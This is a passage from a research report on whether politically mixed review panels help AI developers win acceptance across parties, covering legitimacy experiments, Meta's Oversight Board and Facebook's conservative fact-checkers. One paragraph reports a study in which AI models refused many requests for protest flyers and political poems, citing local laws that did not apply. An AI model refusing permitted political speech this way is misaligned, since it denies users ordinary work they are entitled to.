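| Politically balanced laypeople | 3, no test or discussion | −0.56 |
| Representative laypeople | 3, no test or discussion | −0.73 |
| Platform users | 3, no test or discussion | −1.02 |
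| Algorithm | | −1.20 |
| Head of the company | | −1.39 |
| Coin flip | | −1.39 |

Political balance improves the ratings of a small lay panel. A balanced panel of three laypeople was rated 0.46 points higher than three platform users and 0.17 higher than three people from a representative sample, but still more than half a point below the specialists. Closing that gap took a larger panel, a knowledge test and discussion, which together added 0.54 points. Ratings rose when the panel grew from 3 members to 30 but not when it grew from 30 to 3,000, so a company would not need a huge panel to get the benefit.

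With all these features in place, the balanced panel scored 4.15 and the representative one 4.21, a difference small enough to be chance. The advantage of balance may disappear because a large random sample is already politically mixed. If half the population leaned each way, three people picked at random would all be on the same side a quarter of the time. With 30 people, that would happen about once in 500 million draws. A developer could then choose between the two panels on other grounds, and Coyne's conditions for authority favor the representative one.

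Discussion raised the specialists' score by 0.16 points but barely changed the score of a balanced panel of three without a knowledge test. Martel and colleagues did not ask why. Perhaps participants expected three political opponents to quarrel, or thought the most stubborn member would decide the outcome. Whatever the reason, a company can't assume that discussion among a few conservatives and progressives will impress people.

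AI developers' own leaders and staff make most value choices today. The nearest equivalent in the experiment, the head of the company, was at the bottom of the table and did no better than a coin flip, so almost any panel would look better by comparison. Even the best panels scored close to neutral. On average, participants who imagined losing neither endorsed nor rejected those panels' right to decide.

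These ratings are also for panels that make decisions, while the outside reviewers AI developers have used so far only gave advice. Martel and colleagues did not test whether an advisory panel would get the same credit. The experiment also does not show that people would detect a panel whose members had no real influence, since participants knew only what a short description told them about each panel. If mentioning political balance is enough to raise the ratings, a company could gain some perceived legitimacy by describing its panel well.

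### Republicans, Democrats and experts

Republicans and Democrats gave lay panels similar ratings, but Democrats rated experts much more highly than Republicans did. Democrats preferred the best expert panel to the best lay panel, Republicans preferred the best lay panel, and independents rated the two about equally, at 3.98 for experts and 4.01 for laypeople. But among panels without the extra features, Republicans too rated the subject specialists highest.

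Martel and colleagues conclude that Republicans object more to who the experts are than to expertise itself. They cite as evidence that requiring a knowledge test generally made Republicans more favorable to lay panels. But the test made no detectable difference to their view of the politically balanced panel, perhaps because a test gives someone a chance to filter the members and undo the balance. The experiment offers no way to check this explanation.

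If Republicans do object to who the experts are, a politically mixed panel of experts might win some of them over. The experiment did not include such a panel, since its descriptions of expert panels left out the members' politics and only lay panels could be "politically balanced". So the most thorough study of the question did not test the kind of panel that Forum AI has assembled, with former officials from both parties. Its results are equally compatible with Republican experts raising Republican trust and with Republicans seeing those experts as part of the same elite.

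A developer also has to decide whose acceptance it wants. Specialist panels score very well on average, but their support comes disproportionately from Democrats, while support for large, qualified lay panels is more even. If developers judged panels by maximum equal approval, the standard Stray and colleagues propose for AI answers, a lay panel could be the better choice even if its average score were slightly lower.

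### The decision matters more than the panel

Everyone in that experiment had to imagine disagreeing, so the experiment could not measure the effect of disagreement itself. Participants also never saw a post or a verdict. A smaller, earlier study by Pan and colleagues showed both to 93 American Facebook users, of whom 35% were liberal, 31% conservative and 31% independent. The researchers collected real posts that might count as hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence, and kept nine that people disagreed about strongly. Each participant saw four of them, each with an invented decision to remove the post or leave it up. The study randomly attributed each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants learned only at the end that the decisions were not real.

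Pan and colleagues expected the jury to be rated the most legitimate because it is democratic. Instead, the expert panel scored 1.68 points higher than the jury on a scale with a range of 20, and 1.81 points higher than the algorithm. The other differences among the four decision-makers could have been due to chance. Moving from full disagreement with a decision to full agreement raised perceived legitimacy by about 7.4 points, roughly four times the largest gap between any two decision-makers.

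The effect of agreement was also about equally strong for all four. If people had felt the kind of good will toward expert panels that protected the Supreme Court, their ratings of those panels should have depended less on the verdict. A sample of 93 could easily miss a modest difference, so a panel might still make a disliked decision easier to accept. Still, the result suggests that a developer looking for acceptance should focus first on the answers and then on who approved them. Fewer people would need persuading if both sides rated the answers fairly well, as with those Stray and colleagues found.

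Participants' comments help explain why balance has some value. Their main complaint about the jury, raised by 30%, was that random users would impose their own views. Political balance addresses this complaint, but not the concern of the 26% who worried that nobody had vetted the jurors. Some participants assumed that the experts on the expert panel would be liberals, and one asked, "what are the experts experts in?"

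Just over half of the participants named the algorithm as the most impartial of the four decision-makers, yet they rated its decisions as less legitimate than the expert panel's. People can apparently consider a decision-maker unbiased without wanting it to decide. This matters for systems like Forum AI's, in which AI judges calibrated on experts do the grading. Martel and colleagues suggest that well-chosen panels could lend some of their legitimacy to algorithms by setting the standards the algorithms apply. This is sensible, and several of Pan's participants said they would accept an algorithm under human oversight, but neither study tested the idea.

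### What jurors thought of their own juries

Micek and Solovey (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation*, ran actual juries of politically active Reddit users. Groups of two to five discussed real political posts by text chat and had to decide unanimously what to do with each. About 30 jurors then rated the process. Liberals typically called it a "somewhat" legitimate exercise of a platform's power, while conservatives typically called it "a little" legitimate.

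This gap is weak evidence that conservatives distrust juries, because a difference of that size could be chance in so small a sample (p = 0.075). Each jury was all liberal or all conservative, so the result is also not evidence about politically mixed panels. The researchers sorted recruits this way, without telling them beforehand, to imitate online communities, which tend to be one-sided.

Six jurors warned of bias among moderators, and one described the problem as a group of people "who all think exactly the same". Some wanted moderators with a wider range of views. Conservative jurors also considered the process fair and were satisfied with the verdicts. If the gap in legitimacy is real, these conservatives thought the jury did its job well but doubted that a company had the right to give it that job. Changing the jury's members would not resolve this doubt, which is close to Abiri's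 question of "by what right" a company sets the rules.

The juries also removed far fewer posts than Reddit's own moderators, 8 compared with 148 from the same collections. Changing who decides can greatly change the decisions, so a politically mixed panel might affect acceptance mainly by reaching different ones. An experiment like Pan and colleagues', which attached a panel's name to a fixed decision, cannot detect that effect.

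### Letting the losers see who disagreed

Political scientists call the defeated side's willingness to accept a result "losers' consent." Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tried to increase it by showing people whom they had lost to. They recruited 181 Americans, a balanced mix of liberals, moderates and conservatives, and had them vote on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Every participant then saw each decision go against their vote.

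Before learning the result, about half the participants explored a display of other people in the study, arranged by how strongly each was likely to support the proposal. They had to open at least three profiles, including one person with low support, one with high support and one in between. Each profile had a short life story and recorded excerpts of the person describing relevant experiences.

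Participants who had used the display trusted the decision more than those who saw only the verdict and a brief reason for it, by 0.71 standard deviations, and reported understanding it better, by 0.77. Their opinions on the proposals hardly changed, so they trusted the decision more without coming to agree with it. They were also more willing to abide by it, but this difference was smaller, at 0.34, and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

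The display introduced participants to a range of views and also let them see that they were in the minority, because the researchers had chosen profiles whose average support matched the announced result. Some of the added trust may come from this evidence of a majority. A panel appointed by a company could not offer such evidence, because its members' votes don't show how many people in the country agree with them.

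Half the participants had also given an AI system a 45-minute interview about their lives and opinions. The interview made them feel more heard, but the display raised their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had put more into the process took losing harder. One interviewee said that when a decision went the right way, "they must have listened", but that they wouldn't feel heard if it went the other way. A developer that consults people on both sides of the abortion debate should expect a similar reaction from those who don't get their way.

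AI developers should therefore publish the reasoning of panel members on each side, and perhaps the experiences behind it. If they said only that a politically balanced panel had approved an answer, the losing side would be in much the same position as the participants who saw only the verdict, one of whom told the researchers that the process felt like a "black box".

### Whom people would trust with AI

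These results are hard to apply to AI value choices. Martel and colleagues asked about misleading posts, where a specialist may know whether a claim is true. On a question like abortion, experts might lose some of that advantage, and political balance might matter more. People may also be less willing to let anyone make the choice. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports surveys of 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans about how developers should adjust what AI systems say. Both groups strongly supported adjustments for accuracy and safety. They were less supportive of adjustments to reduce bias or promote an ideal picture of society, which are closer to value choices.

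The recent surveys and experiments closest to this question ask who should regulate, manage or oversee AI. They suggest that people want someone other than the companies to be involved. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, a US poll from spring 2026, respondents preferred shared decision-making to leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between hypothetical plans for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. Participants favored government regulation over self-regulation by companies, but only by about three percentage points. People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China shared this preference, while people in India, South Africa and Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation. An American result about panels may therefore not hold for a chatbot's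 users in other countries.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to design a body that both sides could accept, but views of a particular institution can still follow party lines. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the US government's ability to regulate AI. If trust in a regulator can shift between parties, a politically mixed panel has one advantage over a government agency, because no single election gives one party control of it.

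The evidence is more mixed on whether people want experts or citizens to have the job. Fathom found that 71% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, against 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. But *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different preference in an experiment on AI that helps public agencies make decisions. Participants thought it more legitimate for those responsible for the AI to answer to citizens than to experts or political leaders. The two results may be compatible, since people can want experts to do the technical work of governing and still want those experts to answer to the public.

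It is also unclear how much people want to be involved themselves. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,000 Americans in which 78% said they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI. Yet only 43% of Fathom's respondents called community input into AI decisions "very important", one of the lowest figures among the 20 principles they rated.

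Some people may not trust any of the organizations they are offered. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. Among those who picked a type of organization, more than half chose a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. But the most common single answer was "none of the above". The researchers treat that answer as no opinion, but it could just as well express distrust. If it does, a politically mixed panel would have to win over people who have already rejected every familiar institution.

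The Collective Intelligence Project, which polls people around the world about AI, found in 2025 that they trusted their chatbots but not the companies that make them (*A global snapshot of trust and AI*). People who trust a chatbot may not wonder who reviewed its answers until it says something they find offensive.

Researchers could easily adapt existing studies to test whether a politically mixed panel makes people more willing to accept an answer they dislike. They could take the answers that conservatives or liberals disliked in the work of Stray and colleagues, show them to people on the side that disliked them, and vary who had supposedly approved them: company staff, a representative sample of the public, a panel of experts, or a panel of experts from both parties. They could also vary whether the panel had the power to overrule the company. If conservatives who dislike an answer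 about abortion thought no better of it after hearing that conservative experts had helped approve it, developers would have to justify mixed panels by the faults they catch rather than by greater public acceptance.

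## How much independence and influence did Meta's Oversight Board have?

Meta's Oversight Board has judged the company's decisions about Facebook and Instagram posts for more than five years, so it provides the best record of what happens when a technology company gives a politically mixed panel some real power. Its members have ruled independently of Meta and changed many of the company's practices. But Meta decides which questions they can rule on and how much funding the board gets, and it did not consult them before its most politically charged policy change.

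### How Meta designed the Board

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta (then called Facebook), suggested in April 2018 that the company might need something "almost like a Supreme Court". The law professor Noah Feldman had proposed the idea to its executives as a counterweight to groups that pressed platforms to remove speech. Zuckerberg put more stress on moving some decisions outside the company. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, concludes that the Board's main purpose was to win legitimacy for Meta while Congress and the press were attacking it.

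Meta helped choose the first members and announced them in May 2020. The four co-chairs were Michael McConnell, a conservative legal scholar whom George W. Bush had appointed as a federal judge; Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former Social Democratic prime minister of Denmark; Jamal Greene, a professor of constitutional law at Columbia; and Catalina Botero-Marino, a Colombian lawyer who had monitored freedom of expression for the Inter-American human rights system. The mix was reasonable, though American conservatives could fairly point out that only one of the four was a conservative.

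Each Board panel that hears a case must include someone from the region the post concerns, but no rule reserves seats for conservatives or progressives, and the Board has never promised to be politically balanced. Meta originally planned for 40 members. By July 2026 there were 20, and the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes them as coming from "a variety of political, cultural and professional backgrounds".

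Since the first appointments, the Board has picked its own members without Meta having a say. Members can serve up to three terms of three years, and only independent trustees can remove them. Meta's *Oversight Board Facts* states that former Meta employees cannot join. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take money back if it dislikes a ruling. These protections are much stronger than those Google gave its advisory council.

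Cases reach the Board when a user appeals or when Meta asks for a ruling. Meta has promised to follow the Board's decision about an individual post and, where feasible, to apply it to identical posts in a similar context. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta has to answer publicly but may reject. No court enforces these commitments. In Coyne's terms, the Board has something close to authority over individual posts and provides evidence about everything else.

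### The ruling on Donald Trump

Meta suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on January 7, 2021, the day after a crowd of his supporters stormed the US Capitol. Two weeks later, it asked the Board whether the suspension was right. This was a good test of cross-party acceptance because almost any answer would anger somebody. The Board received 9,666 comments on the case, compared with 245 on all its cases in the second half of 2023. In their comments, Republican members of Congress complained of bias.

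In its decision on May 5, 2021, the Board agreed that Trump had broken the rules by praising the rioters. But it objected to the open-ended suspension, which it called an "indeterminate and standardless penalty" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Taking Stock of Facebook vs Trump*), and gave Meta six months to choose a proper penalty.

Politicians from both parties complained. Kevin McCarthy, who then led the House Republicans and is now one of Forum AI's experts, compared the company to a Democratic campaign group and warned that all conservatives could be next. Frank Pallone, a senior House Democrat, said it would keep promoting divisive content for advertising money with or without Trump. A group of activists and academics calling itself the Real Facebook Oversight Board accused the official board of trying to have it both ways. McConnell explained the decision on *Fox News Sunday*, and the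 Columbia Journalism Review highlighted his comment that Meta's internal rules were "a shambles".

Meta then set the suspension at two years and reinstated Trump in early 2023. The Oversight Board stated that the decision to reinstate him "sat with Meta alone". Twitter and YouTube also let Trump back, suddenly and with little public explanation. Douek observes that critics do not seem to have been any easier on Meta, despite the effort it had made.

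To pass Gibson's test of legitimacy, the Board needed people on the losing side to accept it as the proper body to decide. Republican leaders clearly did not accept it. Their protests are imperfect evidence of what ordinary conservatives thought, because politicians gain from protesting and these leaders were also angry with Meta. Still, nothing in the episode suggests that having a respected conservative as co-chair won the ruling much acceptance on the right.

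Douek, a Stanford law professor, thinks the ruling avoided the question. The Board existed to settle disputes like this one, but it sent the dispute back to Meta. It did much the same when Meta asked whether to keep removing 80 false claims about COVID-19, advising the company to keep its policy for now and reassess each claim. Douek thinks the Board did this because a new institution protects itself by not making powerful enemies.

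The Board's political mix may have contributed as well, because people who disagree about Trump can still agree that a suspension needs an end date. Outsiders cannot check this because the Board publishes no separate dissents and usually summarizes minority views in a sentence or two, without naming the members who held them. The Board missed an opportunity if Fulay and colleagues are right that people trust an unwelcome decision more after learning about those who disagreed with them. A conservative might have taken the suspension more seriously after reading that McConnell had voted to uphold it, and why.

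### What the numbers count

Most figures on the Board's influence come from the Board or from Meta, and both want the Board to look effective.

| Figure | Whose count | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| The Board overturned Meta in 70% of its first 20 decisions | The Board | Meta had already admitted a mistake in some of these cases |
| Meta declined 50 of 251 recommendations by the end of 2023 | The Board | Meta had not necessarily carried out the other 201 |
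| Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025 | Meta | A refusal is also a response |
| Meta has adopted about 75% of more than 300 recommendations | The Board | This includes recommendations adopted only in part |

The first figure makes the Board look more combative than it is. When the Board considers a case, Meta reviews the post again and often finds that its original decision was wrong. In 2022 this happened in 32 of the 50 cases on the Board's shortlist. The Board can still rule on such a case and announce that it has overturned Meta. If it dropped these cases, Meta could escape scrutiny by restoring any post the Board picked. But the figure combines these admitted mistakes with cases in which the Board overruled the company's values.

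The 326 responses come from Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, which Meta published. The 75% comes from two of the Board's members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, who qualify it with "either whole or in part". MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* omits that qualification and reports that Meta "implemented" about 75%. Meta can also be generous when it assesses its own compliance. For example, when the Board asked it to increase its investment in digital literacy programs, Meta promised to continue rolling out its existing programs and recorded the recommendation as implemented in full.

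Some of the changes were substantial. Meta commissioned an independent review of its moderation in Israel and Palestine, which found that unintentional bias had harmed Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. It also agreed to tell people when it removes their posts at a government's request. Civil society groups had raised both issues for years without success. Other changes corrected plain negligence. For example, the Board discovered that Meta had mislaid an internal exception to one of its rules for three years.

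Meta was less cooperative on the most sensitive subjects. It declined to meaningfully investigate its part in spreading the election fraud story that led to the Capitol riot. It would not publish a report on how it enforced its rules during the pandemic, and, against the Board's wishes, it withdrew a request for advice about the war in Ukraine.

The Board's individual rulings cover very little of Meta's content moderation. In 2022 users sent the Board roughly one appeal for every 10,000 pieces of content that Meta acted on, and the Board decided only 45 cases in its first three years. Its recommendations can reach much further because they change the systems behind millions of decisions. But Douek points out that the Board has mostly tracked whether Meta makes a change and has paid little attention to whether the change helps users.

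### Left out in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and loosen its rules on hate speech. Zuckerberg reportedly led the push after meeting President-elect Trump. Meta did not consult the Board, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*.

The Board had no direct way to respond, because it can issue a policy opinion only when Meta asks for one. Instead, it postponed four open hate speech cases and used them to question Meta about the new rules. In April 2025 it criticized the overhaul as "announced hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" (quoted in The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*). It also complained that Meta had published nothing about whether it had studied the human rights risks beforehand.

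The rulings that came with this criticism did not all favor one side. The Board let Meta leave up posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms and told it to remove posts containing racist slurs. The Daily Wire reported the bathroom decision to its conservative readers under the headline *Meta Oversight Board Fumes as Facebook Ends Censorship Initiatives*, which implied that the Board supported censorship. But in its early years the Board had mostly ordered Meta to restore posts, and up to mid-2023 it had concluded in only eight cases that a post should come down.

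Dozens of civil society groups urged the members to resign in protest, and some members of Congress called the Board "toothless". According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*, Paolo Carozza, a Notre Dame law professor on the Board, replied that if everyone resigned, it would hurt only Meta's users, especially the most vulnerable.

Meta later asked for the Board's opinion on replacing fact-checkers outside the United States. The Board has also continued to criticize the company. In October 2026, it faulted Meta for removing content linked to the "No Kings" protests against Trump (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*). Meta attributed the removals to technical glitches.

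### Following the money

Meta initially committed $130 million to the Board's trust and added another $150 million in 2022. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three more years. In early 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. The Board's staff were expecting layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases.

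In May 2026 Meta promised extra money to keep the Board running through 2028. Carozza welcomed the funding in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* but did not name the amount. According to MediaPost, Reuters put it at $13 million, less than half of what Meta had promised in 2024 for a single year. Tolomia (2026) noted in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that the Board's role after 2028 was still uncertain.

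There is no proof that Meta cut the Board's funding to punish it. Platformer mentions more ordinary motives, including the cost of building AI infrastructure and a shift from human moderation to automated systems. But the irrevocable trust protected only the money already in it. A panel that needs the company it reviews to renew its funding every few years has a reason to be careful, even if nobody threatens it.

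To remove this pressure, a developer could give its panel an endowment large enough to cover its costs from investment returns. A panel that costs $30 million a year would need $750 million at a 4% return. That is a lot of money for a review panel, but a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centers could afford it.

### Is the Board a shield for Meta?

Some critics called the Board a sham before it had done much, and in 2021 two of them urged all its members to resign. They feared that it would take the blame for Meta's hardest decisions and make outside regulation seem less urgent. Douek develops this worry by comparing the Board to courts in authoritarian states. A ruler may allow judges real independence on minor matters because their good reputation improves the regime's, while keeping them away from anything that threatens its power. Meta likewise kept its advertising,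 its algorithms for promoting posts and the design of its platforms outside the Board's reach.

Yet Douek does not think the Board is a sham. It has published findings that embarrassed Meta, rejected Meta's reading of the Board's own charter, and won reforms that other outsiders could not. It also did not persuade lawmakers to leave Meta alone, and some used its findings to put more pressure on the company.

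Douek complains that the Board won respect by looking like a court while neglecting the harder parts of its job. Board member Suzanne Nossel told NBC News that "we can't be too tough, lest this experiment kind of fail on inception". The members knew that Meta could start to ignore them, and they seem to have chosen which disputes to pursue with that in mind, though this does not amount to Meta controlling their verdicts.

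The respect that Douek describes also came mostly from journalists, academics, campaigners and officials. They thought the Board worth their time, since they cited its rulings and sent it comments, but this does not show that ordinary users on either side of politics accepted its right to decide.

### The Board's offer to AI companies

The Board can rule against Meta, but it can't work for other companies unless Meta approves changes to the Board's legal documents. The Board has been looking for such work, and some AI companies have privately signaled interest. Engadget reported that Meta had not agreed to the changes as of April 2026. The Board's members have spent years learning confidential details about Meta's systems, and Meta now competes with the AI companies they would advise.

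In July 2026 the Board published its first study of AI models, which describes its members' varied backgrounds. It asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to write material such as protest flyers and poems criticizing governments around the world. According to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*, the Board sorted countries by freedom of speech using rankings from Freedom House, an American democracy group. On average the models refused 14% of requests about the freer countries and 34% about the more restrictive ones. They often cited local laws as the reason, although the Board sent its requests from Australia, where those laws do not apply.

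The study identifies an important value choice, since building a model that helps people mock one government but not another implies a judgment about who deserves protection from criticism. The Board recommended that AI companies disclose government requests that affect their models' answers, but it cannot force them to do so. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that Meta had no role in the research, even though the study tested one of Meta's Llama models.

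Board members have also argued that AI companies need a body like theirs. In early 2026 Nossel, in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, described Anthropic's constitution as "about vibes, not rights". In September she published "Tying Tech to the Mast" in Just Security, a title that alludes to Ulysses, who had his crew bind him so that he could not give in to the Sirens. On October 1 the Board addressed an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

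Yoshino and Lemos set out the most detailed version of the proposal. They want AI companies to set up independent bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed terms, control over their own membership and the power to make some binding decisions. These bodies should judge the company by standards it cannot change at its convenience, such as international human rights law, and publish their reasoning. The company should have to respond publicly to their recommendations. By these standards, they find Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, too secretive. Its governing agreement is not public, and its trustees serve terms of only one year.

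Most of this is good advice, but the Board's strongest power, making binding rulings on individual posts, would be much less effective with a chatbot. When the Board rules that a Facebook post must go back up, the effect is obvious. But a chatbot writes a new answer each time someone asks about abortion, so a ruling on one answer would change little unless the developer turned it into a general rule or used it in training. The Board has only been able to give Meta advice on its general rules. To have real influence over value choices, an AI panel would need binding power over at least some passages of a constitution or Model Spec.

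Human rights law would not settle all of those choices either. It gives good grounds for objecting when a model refuses to criticize a dictator, but it helps much less in deciding how many sentences a balanced answer about abortion should give each side. Douek found that even for social media, the law left most decisions open, and that the Board often presented its own political choices as if the law had required them.

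### What the political mix contributed

The Board's independence came mainly from the trust that funds it and its members' job security, and would have been much the same if every member had been a progressive. Its influence came from its access to information, its publicity and Meta's promise to respond. The worst setbacks also had little to do with who sat on the Board, since different members would not have had the power to stop the 2025 overhaul or make Meta keep paying.

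Political diversity matters more for how people outside Meta saw the Board, and there the results are modest. McConnell could defend the Trump ruling to a conservative audience as few progressives could have. The AI study was also taken seriously on the right. Calvert (2026) treated its findings as a real problem in *Chilling Political Dissent*, an article for the center-right American Enterprise Institute. But that is one article, and American conservatives and liberals can easily agree about censorship by repressive governments.

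When Meta wanted to repair its relations with conservatives in 2025, it changed its policies directly and, a few months later, took on Robby Starbuck as an adviser. It did not ask the conservatives on its own Board for help. Yoshino and Lemos also put little emphasis on political diversity. They advise AI companies to seek members from different regions and cultures, but do not mention members from different parties.

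## Did including conservative fact-checkers win trust across parties?

Facebook began adding conservative outlets to its fact-checking program in 2017, and nothing suggests that Republicans trusted fact-checkers more as a result. Liberals attacked the new partners, conservatives kept attacking the old ones, and in January 2025 Meta ended the program in the United States, saying the checkers were biased. Under the replacement, ordinary users propose corrections, and a correction appears only if users who usually disagree with each other approve it. This rule addresses the charge of bias better than adding partners did, but most proposed corrections never appear.

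### What a "false" rating did

Facebook launched the program in December 2016. In *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News*, Mosseri (2016) wrote that the company could not become an arbiter of truth itself. It therefore paid outside fact-checkers to review suspicious stories, many of them reported by users.

A partner needed certification from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school. The nonpartisanship rule in IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires a checker to apply the same standard of evidence to every claim, no matter who made it, and not to focus unduly on one side. The checker may not support a party or candidate, or campaign on any policy except accuracy and transparency in public debate. Its staff may not express opinions that would make a reasonable person think its work is biased. Outside assessors, such as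 journalism professors and media researchers, judge each applicant against 31 criteria, and the IFCN's advisory board reviews their findings.

The code requires every checker to be impartial rather than balancing checkers of different political leanings, so a conservative checker and a liberal one should in theory reach the same verdicts. Facebook came to rely on this rule while also choosing partners for their politics, which makes sense only if the rule alone doesn't make checkers impartial or doesn't convince people that they are.

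In the program's first year, Facebook marked false stories as "disputed", a label that required at least two fact-checkers, according to Digital Trends' *Facebook’s fake-news flag no longer flies as related articles take over*. Facebook dropped the label in December 2017. Lyons (2017), in *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles*, explained that a strong warning could entrench the beliefs it was meant to correct, and that links to accurate articles did more to reduce sharing. The new system also needed only one checker's review, according to Rappler's *Facebook pulling ‘disputed’ flags from fake news*. Facebook made this change because checkers were scarce, but it let a single organization condemn a story without anyone else's agreement.

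A rating of "false" had serious consequences. Lyons (2018) wrote in *Hard Questions* that Facebook showed a story rated false lower in people's feeds, which cut its future views by more than 80% on average. Facebook also warned anyone about to share the story and notified those who already had. A site that repeatedly shared false stories lost reach for everything it posted and could no longer advertise or earn money on Facebook. To dispute a rating, a publisher had to persuade the fact-checker that had issued it.

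### How conservative partners joined

Quartz's *Facebook’s latest solution to its fake news problem* observed that none of the fact-checking organizations certified by late 2017 leaned conservative. The right-wing site Breitbart accused all of Facebook's partners of left-wing partisanship. Facebook turned to The Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine, and a person briefed on the talks told Quartz that the company wanted to "appease all sides".

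The Weekly Standard had been hostile to fact-checking. Popular Information's *How a right-wing magazine became Facebook's fact checker* quotes one of the magazine's writers telling Mark Zuckerberg, "You're not entitled to your own PolitiFacts". Its editor, Stephen Hayes, told the Columbia Journalism Review that joining was better than complaining from the sidelines, and that the magazine could help conservative readers tell fact from fiction. But the magazine had been sharply critical of Donald Trump, so a Trump supporter who distrusted PolitiFact might not have trusted it much more.

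The IFCN turned down the magazine's first application. The assessor noted that its fact-checking operation had existed in its current form for only three weeks, when the network normally asked for three months of work. The magazine made changes and won approval on December 6, 2017, still before reaching three months. Alexios Mantzarlis, then the IFCN's director, told CJR that the shorter period resulted from a miscommunication, and that Facebook had recommended the magazine because it wanted political balance. Facebook denied forcing the network to accept it. Mantzarlis also said the IFCN's seven-member board was unlikely to be doing the magazine favors, because its two American members came from fact-checking operations that the magazine had criticized for years.

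Mantzarlis did not deny that the magazine was partisan. The IFCN judged only whether the magazine's fact-checking unit was partisan, and the unit's one checker, Holmes Lybrand, wrote neither news nor opinion. An assessor can apply this distinction by reading the unit's articles, but it is much harder to accept for a reader who sees only the magazine's name under a verdict.

The second conservative partner, Check Your Fact, joined in April 2019. It belonged to The Daily Caller, a right-wing site co-founded by the television host Tucker Carlson. According to CJR's *Facebook tries to figure out what a fact is* (2019), Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's head of public policy, had suggested including The Daily Caller, but Check Your Fact at first failed certification because it had not been open enough about its funding. It passed after disclosing that most of its money came from The Daily Caller and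 some from a related foundation with conservative donors.

Liberal activists objected to Check Your Fact because its owner, The Daily Caller, had published a white supremacist. David Sivak, who ran the site, told CJR that its checks were fair and held figures on both sides accountable, including Trump. Its database contained more than 20 checks of Trump's statements, including one that rated his claim that windmills cause cancer as false. Under the IFCN's code, fact-checkers should have this kind of record, but the activists were objecting to the site's owner.

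### The Weekly Standard against ThinkProgress

In September 2018 the liberal site ThinkProgress published an article on Brett Kavanaugh, Trump's nominee to the Supreme Court. It argued that Kavanaugh's testimony, read together with a 2017 speech, showed that he opposed Roe v. Wade, the decision that had legalized abortion nationwide. The headline claimed that Kavanaugh "said he would kill Roe v. Wade". Lybrand rated the article false because Kavanaugh had not said that.

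ThinkProgress replied in *Facebook’s idea of ‘fact-checking’* that "say" can also mean "indicate", and that The Weekly Standard had ignored the article's argument. It pointed out that the magazine was one of only five US outlets that could issue such ratings, and that no left-leaning outlet could. The other four were the Associated Press, FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and Snopes. A conservative would have counted one ally and several opponents among the five. Each side believed the panel was tilted against it because they disagreed about whether the other four were nonpartisan.

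The rating looked like a threat to ThinkProgress, which got 10% to 15% of its readers from Facebook. A group that had shared the article found Facebook's warning "threatening". The article still drew about three times the traffic of an average ThinkProgress story, CJR reported, probably helped by the dispute.

Many progressives rejected The Weekly Standard as a fact-checker, not just its verdict on a ThinkProgress headline. Judd Legum, ThinkProgress's founder, wrote that Facebook's program existed "to appease the right wing". Common Dreams (2018) quoted the journalist Dan Froomkin, who called the magazine a "non-reality-based" organization that Facebook had let in for the sake of balance. But some liberals agreed with the verdict. William Saletan of the liberal magazine Slate wrote that the headline was false, and TheBlaze (2018) quoted him approvingly to its conservative readers. The Weekly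 Standard had offered to lift the rating if ThinkProgress changed the headline, which seems fair.

The newsletter Poynter (2018) describes this as a daily difficulty for fact-checkers, who miss what a claim conveys if they read it too literally and end up judging opinions if they read it too freely. On that view, Lybrand had a defensible case against the headline, but condemning the whole article for it was harsh. Kavanaugh did vote to overturn Roe in 2022, so the article was right about the nominee even though its headline was literally untrue.

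A liberal checker could have read the headline just as literally. ThinkProgress would still have been annoyed, but it could not have told its readers that a conservative magazine had silenced it. Adding a conservative partner gave liberals a new reason to distrust the program.

### Did conservatives come to trust fact-checkers?

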